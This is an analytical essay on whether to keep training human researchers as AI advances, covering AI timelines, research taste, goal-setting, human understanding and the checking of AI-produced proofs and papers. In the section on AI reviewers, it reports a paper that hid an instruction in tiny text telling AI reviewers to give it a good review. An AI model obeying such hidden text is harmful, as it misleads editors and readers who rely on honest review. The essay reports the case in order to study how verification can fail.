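People give three reasons why AI would make long investments in research capacity pointless: AI will solve the problems itself, it will kill everyone, or it will change the world so much that today's plans no longer apply. AI may not solve everything, because intelligence alone may not remove obstacles such as laws, politics, missing data and ethical limits on experiments with people. The threat of extinction removes only part of the expected value of other work unless extinction is very likely, and few people think the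 risk of nuclear war is a reason to stop everything else. If a field pauses until the effects of AI are clearer, it loses expertise. Much of today's work on AI could also become obsolete as AI changes, so the third reason applies to that work too.

A reader objected that most people who favour AI work don't expect other work to become useless. They think AI matters so much more that they would favour AI work anyway. If AI work nearly always matters more, it makes no difference whether AI also undercuts other work. Clatterbuck accepted that the undercutting question would be unimportant if other projects were "never undercut but always outweighed", but doubted that this holds in general. The best use of money also depends on what other people already fund and on what each person or organisation does well.

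The two questions are connected because undercutting changes one side of the comparison. Suppose that without AI a training programme would return 10 times its cost, and the best alternative returns 5 times its cost. At a 7 percent hazard, the programme returns 3.2 times its cost if *r* is 0, which is less than the alternative. It returns 5.2 times its cost if *r* is 0.3, slightly more than the alternative, and 13.4 times if *r* is 1.5. If the alternative returned 100 times its cost, it would be the better choice in all three cases. How far AI undercuts research capacity therefore matters when the alternatives are of roughly similar value, as they probably are when a government chooses between research programmes, but it matters much less to a donor who thinks that preventing a catastrophe is hundreds of times more valuable than anything else.

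Another reader proposed a milder rule, under which AI takes perhaps 50 to 90 percent off the value of other work. The reply was that no single discount fits every project, since AI can also make work more valuable. A sceptic elsewhere in the discussion doubted that this happens often, because a project that looked good before anyone considered AI will seldom look much better afterwards. The Rethink Priorities team gave the example of restricting the sale of ingredients for biological weapons, which does only limited good while most would-be attackers don't know how to make a weapon. If AI supplies the knowledge, the ingredients become the main obstacle and the restrictions matter far more. The sceptic's doubt is a sensible starting point for most projects but a weaker one for research capacity, because AI does the same work as researchers and is therefore likely to raise or lower their value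 a great deal.

According to the discussion, people who ask only whether their present work will still be useful can usually find a reason to say yes. They learn more by asking what they would do if they were starting now, because rapid progress in AI would probably change which options are best. A university that defends every existing programme as preparation for AI has probably asked only the first, easier question.

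### Choosing among skills and choosing whether to train

The econometrician Isaiah Andrews (2026) wrote *Some Thoughts on AI and Research* in April for the doctoral students he advises at MIT. Andrews considers three cases:

| Case | What AI can do | What a student should learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All intellectual tasks better than people | Skills probably no longer matter |
| 2 | Much better at what it already does fairly well, still below good human work elsewhere | Scarce skills that AI lacks |
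| 3 | Only modestly more than in April 2026 | How to make full use of AI |

To illustrate the middle case, Andrews supposes that AI becomes excellent at coding, writing and proofs but stays poor at taste, judgement and choosing problems. People with those last three abilities would then be paid very well. Andrews considered it implausible that progress would level off, and the mathematical results since April make that even less plausible. Even the models of that time had changed economics research a great deal. GPT 5.4 Pro was already much better than Andrews at proofs in convex analysis, a branch of mathematics that econometricians often use.

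If AI does everything better, every skill a student learns now has a low return, so Andrews concludes that this possibility shouldn't play a big role in choosing among skills. Andrews advises students to learn to use AI and check its output, and from their third year to attend at least one lunch talk and one seminar in applied economics every week to find out which problems researchers face.

The reasoning holds for a choice among skills. Suppose a student can learn either proof techniques or problem selection, and neither has any value if AI does everything. A higher chance of that case shrinks the expected return of both by the same proportion, so their ranking doesn't change. The student still has to think carefully about the other two cases. *Training for Obsolescence* (2025) models one way to misjudge them. AI can make a skill easier to teach while also lowering the wage it will later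 earn, so an education planner who notices only the easier teaching will train too many people in the skills that AI is about to replace.

The reasoning fails when one of the options has value in every case. Suppose training is worth 65 on average if AI does not take over all intellectual work and nothing if it does, while the savings from a well-paid job are worth 30 either way. Training is the better choice only if the chance of AI taking over all that work is below about 54 percent, so the decision has to take that probability into account. Andrews recognises this limit. The advice is for students who have already decided to stay in research, and the notes mention that others recommend responding by earning as much as possible now. Governments face the same kind of choice when they decide between training scientists and spending on something whose value doesn't depend on human skill.

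Timing complicates Andrews's cases, which describe where AI ends up, because people can earn a good deal from a skill before AI gets there. If AI will do everything in eight years, a skill that pays from next year is worth more than one that pays from year seven, even though both end up worthless. A student who completely ignores the case where AI does everything will therefore put too little weight on quick returns.

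Sohl-Dickstein's advice on career risk depends on a similar step. He argued in the talk that because AI creates a risk no career choice can remove, people gain less by playing it safe and should pursue what they most want to do. This follows only if the risk is about the same whatever they choose. Someone with savings, or a job that requires physical presence, may be much less exposed than a new postdoc.

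### How much weight early arrival deserves

Lawsen argues that whether to do a PhD depends much more on how well it suits the person than on when AI arrives. One reason is that forecasts of its arrival spread over many years, but people read the median as if it were a date. When Lawsen wrote, in early 2023, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the forecasting site Metaculus was July 2027, but forecasters gave only a 7 percent chance to 2027 itself and an 11 percent chance to dates after 2049. They put the chance that AGI was more than six years away at 41 percent, and the chance that it had already arrived at 9 percent. Lawsen calculated that even if work done after AGI were worth nothing, a six-year delay would leave a career with 41/91, or 45 percent, of its value. A doctorate would be worth the delay if it slightly more than doubled what the person could achieve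 each year.

The same calculation can test how much the date matters. With a constant hazard of 7 percent a year, a six-year delay is worthwhile if it makes later work at least 1.5 times as valuable. At 20 percent, the later work has to be at least 3.3 times as valuable. The date therefore matters a good deal for students with other good options, though perhaps less than whether the doctorate suits them. Lawsen adds that some careers require a PhD, so students who skip it end up in a different career instead of reaching the same one earlier.

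One reader objected that earlier arrival of powerful AI should raise the standard of personal fit for a doctorate, so that fewer people start one, which fits the numbers. Another argued that early work is worth more than late work in a young field such as AI safety. If the field grows by 10 to 20 percent a year, community-building done a year earlier is worth that much more. Ten people working for ten years can also solve problems that a hundred people can't solve in one. Lawsen replied that a doctorate mostly replaces a person's least experienced years, and that researchers who work closer to the arrival of powerful AI will know better what they are dealing with. It is also easier to leave a PhD than to start one later.

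In a more general version of the argument for urgency, people should act as if AI will arrive soon because they can do the most good if it does. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, disputes this. Taylor and MacAskill compare scenarios in which AI research is fully automated in 2027, 2035 and 2045. They weigh each scenario by its probability multiplied by its leverage, meaning how much good a given effort would do if that scenario came true.

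The leverage of work to prevent AI systems from seizing control depends on how much the work reduces the risk and how good the future would be if people kept control. Taylor and MacAskill estimate that a future without such a takeover would be 30 to 50 percent more valuable if automation came in 2035 than if it came in 2027, mainly because a sudden change in 2027 could leave a handful of people with nearly all the power. They also estimate that the 2035 future would be 55 to 90 percent more valuable than one in which automation came in 2045, when authoritarian governments might have more influence. Cutting the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

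Taylor and MacAskill think that experienced people who can start at once may well meet that test and should concentrate on AI arriving early. They think funders should plan for a date closer to 2035, because funders need time to spend large sums well. For work that would improve the future in other ways, they tentatively favour planning for 2045. They call their estimates rough and say that a slightly different model could have reversed the order of the dates. For decisions about research capacity, their reasoning is more useful than their estimates, which concern the long-run effects of AI.

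If a doctorate has no residual value, most of its expected value comes from futures in which AI arrives late. In the worked example, with a 7 percent hazard, the chance that AI takes more than 15 years to arrive is only 35 percent, but those futures supply 79 percent of the doctorate's expected value. A funder who thinks *r* is close to zero should therefore judge new doctoral programmes mainly by how much good they would do if AI came late, and then ask whether late arrival is likely enough to justify the cost.

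Taylor and MacAskill also expect that if AI research is automated by 2027, a shortage of skilled people will limit efforts to reduce the risks more than a shortage of money. New organisations would have too little time to start up and train staff, so tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend usefully. This weakens the case for moving money from science to AI safety now, because AI safety needs trained researchers too. The shortage is a reason to fund researchers who already have most of the skills and could change subject within months, but not a doctorate that begins in 2027, since the student would finish too late to help.

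## Who chooses the questions, and whether human understanding is itself a goal

The waste argument holds only if trained people are of little use once AI can do most research. A common reply is that somebody will still have to decide what to study and whether the results are any good. Bessis expects people to keep that job for the foreseeable future, because these questions are never well posed.

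The reply conflates claims about ability, authority and purpose. People may have better research taste than AI. They may be entitled to set the goals of research even if their taste is worse. And human understanding may be part of what research is for, in which case research that nobody understands has partly failed. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, a patients' charity can reasonably set goals for research into its disease even if none of its trustees could tell a promising experiment from a hopeless one. The claims also justify different amounts of training, because taste is a reason to train people only while theirs is better than AI's, whereas authority and understanding would still matter however good AI became.

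### Research taste

The best argument that people will stay ahead of AI at choosing research questions is that AI improves fastest on work a computer can check, while the worth of a question may take decades to become clear. In *Terence Tao*, an interview with the UCLA mathematician, Patel gives the example of Copernicus, whose model of circular orbits around the sun predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older model. Astronomers who judged theories by accuracy alone would have rejected the better idea. It survived because of judgement that Patel thinks nobody can yet describe well enough to train an AI on.

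Taste may also be more valuable for now because AI produces so many ideas. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, Tao argues that researchers can now generate thousands of theories for one problem, so the hard part is evaluating them.

Tests so far suggest that people are better than AI at choosing what to pursue. The AI agents that attempted two open-ended research questions lacked the judgement to pursue their own early hypotheses. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, a review of AI in science, adds two cases. Sakana's AI Scientist often labelled its ideas as novel when they weren't. Google's Co-Scientist proposed a supposedly new target for treating a form of leukaemia, but the chemist Derek Lowe pointed out that others had already investigated it. Lowe also thought that people had done much more of the framing and selecting than Co-Scientist's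 creators acknowledged. Both systems are older than the best models of late 2026, but in a talk at Harvard, Tao still counted posing new questions and explaining theorems among the things people do much better than AI, according to Soha's *Terence Tao kêu gọi chuyển sang Toán học 2.0* (2026).

The main objection is that this lead may be small and brief. Human taste is not especially reliable. Kepler, who discovered the laws of planetary motion, first believed a beautiful but wrong theory that fitted the planets' orbits around the five Platonic solids. Bessis thinks much academic research creates no meaningful value, so AI might surpass the average researcher's taste long before it surpasses the best researchers'. Slow feedback also limits people as well as AI. A scientist may live to see how a few dozen choices turned out, while an AI can learn from records of how millions did.

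Several mathematicians at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians told Understanding AI that AI would be poor at theory-building, which means inventing new definitions and frameworks. Tsimerman was sceptical, having watched similar predictions fail. An older defence, from Jordan Ellenberg's *How Not to Be Wrong* (2014), is that mathematicians reclassify whatever machines can do as computation and move on to something harder. That has worked for decades, but it depends on there always being something harder that people do better. Economists sometimes build the same assumption into their models. The model in *AI in Science*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, assumes, rather than shows, that human judgement is indispensable where data are sparse.

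People probably have better taste than AI today. But AI has improved so fast at everything else in mathematics that it would be rash to assume their lead will last a whole scientific career.

### What scientists study when they use AI

AI can also change which problems people choose. The largest study of this is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), which covers 41,298,433 papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excludes mathematics and computer science because those fields develop AI methods themselves. Hao and colleagues trained a language model to recognise AI use from titles and abstracts, and it identified 310,957 papers that had used AI, or 0.75 percent of the total.

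Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who didn't and received 4.84 times more citations, but their papers covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues placed each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest member. This distance was 4.63 percent shorter for the median batch of AI papers than for the median batch of papers that didn't use AI. The narrowing appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields.

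Papers citing the same AI paper cited one another 22 percent less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper, a pattern Hao and colleagues describe as "lonely crowds" around popular topics. Whether scientists used AI on a topic had almost nothing to do with its popularity, earlier impact or funding, but seemed to depend heavily on the supply of data.

These figures are weak evidence of which topics AI would choose, because people chose nearly all the topics and most of the papers used machine learning from before the era of language models. Hao and colleagues also could not fully establish that AI caused the differences. They compared batches of papers, so science as a whole may not have become narrower, especially if AI helps people publish more. Some of the gap might come from wording, since abstracts that mention neural networks resemble each other whatever their subject.

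If available data attract scientists who use AI, then AI that supplies missing data should spread them across more subjects, and there is some evidence that it does. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein structures that nobody has measured. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that after AlphaFold's release, basic research on proteins with no known structure rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on proteins that already had one, but found no such shift in early drug development. Funders who worry that AI narrows research could therefore pay for data on neglected subjects instead of restricting AI.

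### Who has the right to set goals

Taste helps a researcher see that one question about malaria is more promising than another. Whether a country should spend its money on malaria or on black holes depends instead on what people value and who will live with the results. This is the best argument for letting people set the goals even if AI has better taste.

Many mathematicians think the wrong people are already setting the goals in their field. On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a joint declaration. Tao, who signed it, posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September. The medallists argued that AI companies' goals are "severely misaligned" with those of mathematicians, and that the companies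 harm mathematics by treating its famous problems as benchmarks. They complained that rushed announcements left no time to explain new methods or credit earlier work, according to Vedomosti's *Ведущие математики мира заявили об опасности ИИ для науки* (2026). They still expect AI to improve and speed up research if the people who control it choose well, according to Crónica's *Élite matemática mundial alerta choque entre la IA y los objetivos* (2026).

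The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, warned that researchers will choose questions for "their amenability to A.I. methods" instead of their significance (quoted in New Savanna, 2026). Mathematics attracts AI companies partly because computers can check formal proofs automatically, according to The Next Web's report on the declaration.

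M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, criticises the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Doğan writes that nobody should have expected large corporations to share mathematicians' goals, and that universities spent decades rewarding the number of papers before blaming machines for being good at producing them. Both points are fair, and they show that this is a dispute between two groups of people, since staff at OpenAI decided to pursue Navier–Stokes. Keeping humans in charge of goals would not settle which humans should choose them.

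A harder objection is that AI could learn what people want. The Transmitter's *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?* predicts that people will steer research only until AI is better than they are at identifying which scientific questions they want answered. An AI that had interviewed every patient with a rare disease might well choose better research priorities for those patients than a committee of professors would.

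Such an AI would still be serving goals that came from people, so the objection is stronger against the committee than against the principle. The Transmitter also describes a practical difficulty, which is that scientists often begin with a vague question that they can make precise only once they work with the data. In neuroscience even "activity" and "correlation" have several definitions, and the choice between them can change the answer. Someone who states a goal once and returns a year later may get an excellent answer to a question they didn't mean to ask. To stay in charge, people need to understand the choices that come up during the research, at least those that affect what the answer means.

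### How many people goal-setting needs

Setting broad research priorities takes few scientists or none, because patients, voters and ministers can say what matters to them. Experts are needed to judge which questions can be answered and to notice when a project has drifted from its aim.

Hao and colleagues divide six natural sciences into more than 200 subfields, so 500 is a plausible round number of subfields across all subjects. If experts work for 30 years, the United States would have to replace one in thirty each year. It now awards 58,131 research doctorates a year. The last column covers the case where only one trainee in ten turns out to have good enough judgement and nobody can tell in advance which one.

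| Experts per subfield | Experts in total | New experts needed each year | Doctorates needed if one trainee in ten is suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 170 (0.3% of today's doctorates) | 1,700 (3%) |
| 50 | 25,000 | 830 (1.4%) | 8,300 (14%) |
| 200 | 100,000 | 3,300 (6%) | 33,000 (57%) |

Ten people per subfield is probably too few to set research goals. They would have trained together and would share the same fashions, and an AI company could quickly hire most of them. Two hundred seems more than necessary. If each subfield needs 50 people, goal-setting justifies about a seventh of today's doctoral training, and much less if universities can spot good judgement early. The need for people to set goals is therefore a strong reason to keep training researchers, but a weak reason to train as many as now. Checking AI's results may require many more people than choosing its questions.

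### Understanding as an end in itself

Mathematicians have long valued understanding above results. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) recounts that the Fields medallist William Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding, rather than how they prove theorems. *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) calls expanding human understanding the primary goal of mathematics. Peter Scholze, also a Fields medallist, concludes that mathematics can thrive only in a community of human mathematicians (quoted in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*).

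The September declaration rests on the same idea. Its signatories call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. According to The Decoder, Tao thinks people who write proofs gain expertise, discover new directions and record instructive dead ends, and that AI proofs lack these side effects. OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper contained little of the explanation mathematicians usually provide, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*.

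Much of this, however, defends understanding as a means to other ends. The medallists fear that a flood of true-or-false answers will "destroy fertile ground", and that ideas conceived by AI will never become fully alive without trained mathematicians to develop them. If AI could develop the ideas as well, there would be much less reason for that fear. That would leave the belief that it is good for people to understand things, whatever comes of it.

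Not all mathematicians share that belief to the same degree. Timothy Gowers, a medallist who declined to sign, agrees that the field is in crisis. But *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a spectrum, from mathematicians who want understanding so that they can solve problems to those who solve problems so that they can understand. Gowers doesn't want to tell a large part of the profession that its temperament is wrong. Tsimerman is at the problem-solving end. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he says of mathematics up close that "you just want to win", and he has stopped taking graduate students because the career they would be preparing for may not exist. If machines always solve the problems first, many people who do mathematics to solve problems might not want to continue.

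The mathematicians at the congress who expected AI to overtake them still denied that it would then have "solved" mathematics. They told Understanding AI that it might change which aims people pursue but wouldn't remove their reasons for doing mathematics. For Tsimerman, it could remove the main reason. His loss would be real, but losing a private pleasure is a weaker claim on public money than losing something everyone can share.

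Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues against giving understanding special status, calling it partly a luxury in the first reply published by Proofs and Prompts. Mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully understood, and the proof that classifies the finite simple groups is too long for any one person to absorb. Finding longitude was once a great scientific problem, and nobody now regrets that satellites do it.

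### A field that no person understands

To separate understanding from its uses, suppose that an AI answers every question in immunology correctly and raises the next ones itself, but no person understands the field. Its treatments work, and everyone has good reason to trust it. Most patients would gladly take the treatments. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works, and few people think those prescriptions were a failure. The lack of human understanding would be a loss, but a small one next to the lives saved.

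In cosmology, by contrast, if an AI worked out what happened in the first second of the universe and no person could follow the answer, it is hard to say who would have gained anything. Hardly anyone uses cosmology to make things. People study it because they want to understand the universe, and a correct answer stored on a computer doesn't satisfy that wish. Much of pure mathematics is similar, although parts of it turn out to be useful later. Understanding is therefore a major goal in some fields and a minor one in others. Hindustan Times replies to the medallists that extra knowledge can hardly leave humanity worse off. That argument is convincing for immunology, but it doesn't address the reason people study cosmology.

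Doğan asks why people assume that AI will become superb at proofs but stay poor at understanding, and there is no obvious reason to assume this. If AI can also explain its answers, anyone willing to study could understand cosmology without discovering any of it, much as students understand calculus without having invented it. Understanding would then require learners and teachers, but not necessarily human researchers.

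Some mathematicians would answer that understanding comes from the struggle. Hugo Duminil-Copin, another signatory, compares an AI proof to being dropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it. Gowers recalls that at about 11 he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but discovered patterns in the differences between successive powers that helped him years later. He had started with the case of cubes, which Euler had settled more than 200 years before, but he still learned from it because he didn't know the answer. If that holds at higher levels, people could keep learning by working on problems even after AI had solved them all. It is less clear that many would spend years on a problem whose answer they could look up.

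### How much public money understanding could justify

Suppose that maintaining human understanding of a subject takes about as many people as setting its goals, say 25,000 across all subjects. At $200,000 each in salary and overheads, they would cost $5 billion a year. Training their successors, at about $300,000 per doctorate, would add $0.25 billion a year if every trainee stayed and $2.5 billion if one in ten did. The total would be $15 to $22 a year per American, or less than 1 percent of US R&D spending. The head count is a guess, but even several times as many people would cost a small part of the present research budget.

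Voters already pay for some knowledge with little practical use. The Rubin Observatory has an authorised cost of $571 million, and most of its findings will interest people without making them richer. Spending ten times that every year on human understanding that AI no longer needs would be harder to defend. Bessis, who left a permanent research post at 35 after questioning his value to the world, thinks there is very little demand for academic research outside fields such as engineering and biomedicine. Understanding AI mentions a recent White House report that argued for moving money away from "legacy" research institutions, using AI in mathematics as a case study.

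People's love of the subject would not be enough either. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* argues that the delight of discovery is real but has never sustained science at scale, which also needs jobs, careers and the admiration of colleagues. A government that wanted people to go on understanding cosmology would have to pay them openly to do it, as it pays for museums and orchestras. This would cost less if the same experts also set goals and checked AI's results, since one salary would cover all three.

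## Checking the research that AI produces

Verification means establishing that a result is correct and answers the question asked. It has never needed many resources of its own, because researchers who work on a problem for a year check most of the work along the way, and a journal then asks two or three volunteers to spend several hours each reviewing it. If AI does the year's work in an afternoon, the researchers' own checking disappears and only the journal's review is left.

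### More results than anyone can read

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) of Purdue University gave groups of ordinary commercial coding agents a topic or a whole field, access to papers and software, and an instruction to make progress and not stop. They supplied no scientific ideas. The agents ran on one machine, mostly using Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, under subscriptions that cost $800 a month. Within weeks, the agents had produced material for 45 papers in optimisation theory and physical science, including 22 complete drafts, and 8 proposals for experiments in catalysis. On the first day of one run, they wrote more notes than the two researchers could read in a week.

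If checking each of the 53 items for correctness, novelty and usefulness took three days, one person would need about 160 working days, or more than seven months, to check them all. Gusev and Bernal Neira think three days is probably too few. They have found no major scientific error so far, but they haven't finished reading, and they chose fields that they or their colleagues know well. The study is better evidence that a backlog exists than it is of the quality of the work in it.

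They also cite a survey of 637 American and British scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Among those who save time with AI, 46 percent spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Most spend a quarter or less, so the typical scientist in this group still saves time after checking.

Many of the extra papers end up on arXiv, a site where researchers post work before peer review. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, compared with 20,569 two years earlier, and that they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, as a stopgap. Rejected papers count towards the limit, because they use up moderators' time too, and a joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it, according to The Insider. Five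 co-authors can still post ten papers a month by taking turns. Even a stricter cap would only protect the moderators, and wouldn't help readers work out which papers are right.

### A model of what checking costs

Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu built a model of this imbalance in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They rank tasks from the easiest to automate (*i* = 0) to the hardest (*i* = 1). Having AI do task *i* costs

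c_A(i) = i / K

where K is computing power multiplied by the knowledge that AI can draw on. Having a person check the result costs

c_H(i) = w × t(i) / S

where w is the expert's pay, t(i) is the time before the truth comes out, and S is the expert's experience. Faulty code may fail within milliseconds, but a bad investment can take years to show. Experience makes checking cheaper because experts can often foresee how something will turn out.

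Suppose an expert costs $1,000 a day and has an experience level of 10. Checking a claim whose truth emerges after 100 days costs $10,000, and checking one that takes ten years costs $365,000. A funder who will pay at most $50,000 per check can afford to check only the 100-day claim. Doubling K halves the cost of producing each claim but doesn't change the cost of checking it.

The model's "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that AI can do more cheaply than people, minus the share whose results people can afford to check. As K grows, the first share approaches 100 percent, while the second stays the same or falls because AI also takes over the junior work through which people gain experience. The gap can understate the problem, because some of the tasks people can afford to check are ones that AI can't do more cheaply. If AI can do 60 percent of tasks more cheaply and people can afford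 to check 50 percent, the gap is 10 percentage points. But if only 35 percent of tasks are in both groups, people can't afford to check AI's work on 25 percent of all tasks.

Two of the model's assumptions matter most for research. The first is that the cost of checking includes the whole wait until the truth comes out, because the expert is liable for any mistake in the meantime. This fits an investor better than a scientist, who can do other work while an experiment runs. The second, more important assumption is that AI cannot do the checking cheaply. Catalini, Hui and Wu allow firms to use AI as a checker, but they add a large penalty for errors that the checker shares with the AI it checks, and they assume the size of that penalty instead of measuring it.

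They also define verification as only the checks that computers can't do. Once a computer can carry out a check, for instance by running a test, they count it as production. No advance in automatic checking can therefore contradict the model. It is more useful to ask how much checking is left for people, which differs greatly between a proof, a data analysis and an experiment.

### Proofs

Lean is a language for writing mathematics in which a computer checks every step of a proof. If the computer accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the assumptions, however long the argument is and whoever wrote it. People check proofs less reliably. Gusev and Bernal Neira recall that referees spent years on a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and could not certify it, though a computer later did. Physicists widely used the generalised quantum Stein's lemma,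 published in 2010, for thirteen years before anyone found a gap in its proof. Lean has now accepted a new proof of the lemma.

Writing a proof in Lean used to take so much expert labour that few people did it, but with AI it takes much less. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to find their Navier–Stokes proof, and formalising and checking it took another 17. The method can also extend to other sciences where the reasoning is mathematical. Researchers have already used Lean to write out two theories of how gases bind to surfaces, with the assumptions made explicit, and Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that AI agents now make it practical to build whole libraries of checked results in such fields. The best reply to the claim that checking can't get cheaper is that its cost can fall with the cost of computing where people can state exactly what they want.

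A proof establishes only the statement that was proved. For example, a proof that a program can't crash on any input up to a certain size leaves out larger inputs, and someone has to decide whether that matters. The statement can also be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose an engineer asks for a proof that a sorting program always returns a list in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list passes, because the engineer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

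The Navier–Stokes result raises the same problem at the highest level of mathematics. OpenAI proved a version of the prize problem in which a smooth outside force drives the fluid. The prize rules allow this version, but most mathematicians had in mind one with no such force. Some of them argue that the proof sidesteps the real question, according to Hindustan Times. A computer can't settle this dispute because it is about what people meant to ask. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, said in September that the problem "has apparently been settled", but it has not yet ruled on the result.

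In October, researchers found places where the written proof and the Lean version don't fully match, though they did not show that the result was wrong. A reader who trusts Lean therefore still has to compare the theorem's statement in Lean with the one in the paper. That is far less work than reading 166 pages of proof, but it takes someone who understands both statements.

Lean can't check whether a result is new, either. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had actually found published solutions that the keeper of the problem list had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Checking the proofs would not have exposed the error.

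### The 722 papers

OpenAI's October release of 722 papers shows that mathematics is still far from checking everything by machine. About 42 percent of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. It also revised 14 more, some of which needed their proofs repaired, as Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* recounts. OpenAI said it had found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

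The three papers are 0.4 percent of the total, but they are only the ones that one company found in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain possibly serious errors. He is concerned about the papers that have no Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 papers in number theory, his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have released the Lean-checked papers first. That would have taken OpenAI little effort and saved readers a good deal of work.

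The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, objected to the release as a whole. It called publishing so many files at once a demonstration of power, not scholarship, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. The complaint is partly about who has to do the work. OpenAI chose when and how much to publish, and left much of the checking to mathematicians it doesn't employ. It has since promised workshops and conferences to help them.

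### Data analyses and experiments

AI makes it easy enough to rerun data analyses routinely, which would be an improvement. In a 2018 study cited by Gusev and Bernal Neira, researchers asked for the data and code behind 204 papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26 percent. More recently, an AI agent tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics and raised substantive concerns about roughly two-fifths of the papers.

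Rerunning an analysis catches mistakes in how it was carried out, but a bad analytical choice gives the same wrong answer every time. Suppose an AI analyses a drug trial and leaves out the patients who stopped taking the drug. The code runs without errors and shows a large benefit, but many of those patients stopped because the drug made them feel worse. To notice the problem, a reader has to know why patients leave trials. Current AI reviewers are also better at finding technical errors than errors of judgment. In tests that Gusev and Bernal Neira describe, automated checkers with access to a computation's logs caught nearly all the failures that researchers had planted, but caught fewer mismatches between a paper and its code. Agents that reviewed student projects reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context.

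Checking claims about the world requires new observations. Nobody will know how good the 8 catalysis proposals from the Purdue agents are until a chemist runs the experiments. When teams repeated published experiments, they confirmed 36 percent of the results they tested in psychology and 61 percent in experimental economics. Careful readers had access to all those papers, but reading them had not been enough to check the results. The model's t(i) fits claims like these best. Neither a person nor an AI can confirm in one year that a treatment keeps patients alive for ten, although either might find a reason to doubt it sooner.

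### AI as a reviewer

Much checking depends on judgement rather than formal proof or experiment. Someone has to judge whether an argument holds, whether a method suits the question, or whether the answer matters. Journals rely on human reviewers for this, but in controlled trials reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted into papers. Training the reviewers helped little, so an AI reviewer wouldn't have to be very good to match even trained ones.

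The Purdue agents reviewed each other's work and found every error that Gusev and Bernal Neira know of in the output. Nobody else had looked at the work by then, so this isn't evidence that people would have missed those errors. In one case, the agents had written a program to check lower bounds for optimisation problems, and they reported that it had certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. Other agents later discovered, without human help, that the program was accepting steps it should have rejected. When they rechecked the records, they could confirm only 188 of the bounds, though a new run brought the total to 203.

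Relying on many AI reviewers is risky because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one experiment, nine AI judges agreed so often when they were wrong that the panel was equivalent to only about two independent judges. If each reviewer misses 70 percent of errors, nine independent reviewers would together miss about 4 percent, but two would miss 49 percent. Using models from different companies helps, though they learn from much of the same text. These shared mistakes support the direction of the penalty in Catalini, Hui and Wu's model, but they don't show that it is large enough to make AI checking worthless.

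Authors can also deceive AI reviewers. One published biomechanics paper contained an instruction to give it a good review, in tiny type that matched the colour of a graph, and the publisher later retracted the paper. Sometimes an AI reviewer is too harsh. The mathematician Melissa Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's best-known new results, and it called the result a serious hallucination, according to Channel 24's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*. That doesn't show the result is wrong, because a weaker model may be unable to follow a stronger one's argument.

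AI can already check proofs and rerun code cheaply, and it is getting better at ordinary reviewing at low cost. It is least able to judge whether a result answers the intended question and to catch mistakes that AI systems share.

### What a pass from an automated checker is worth

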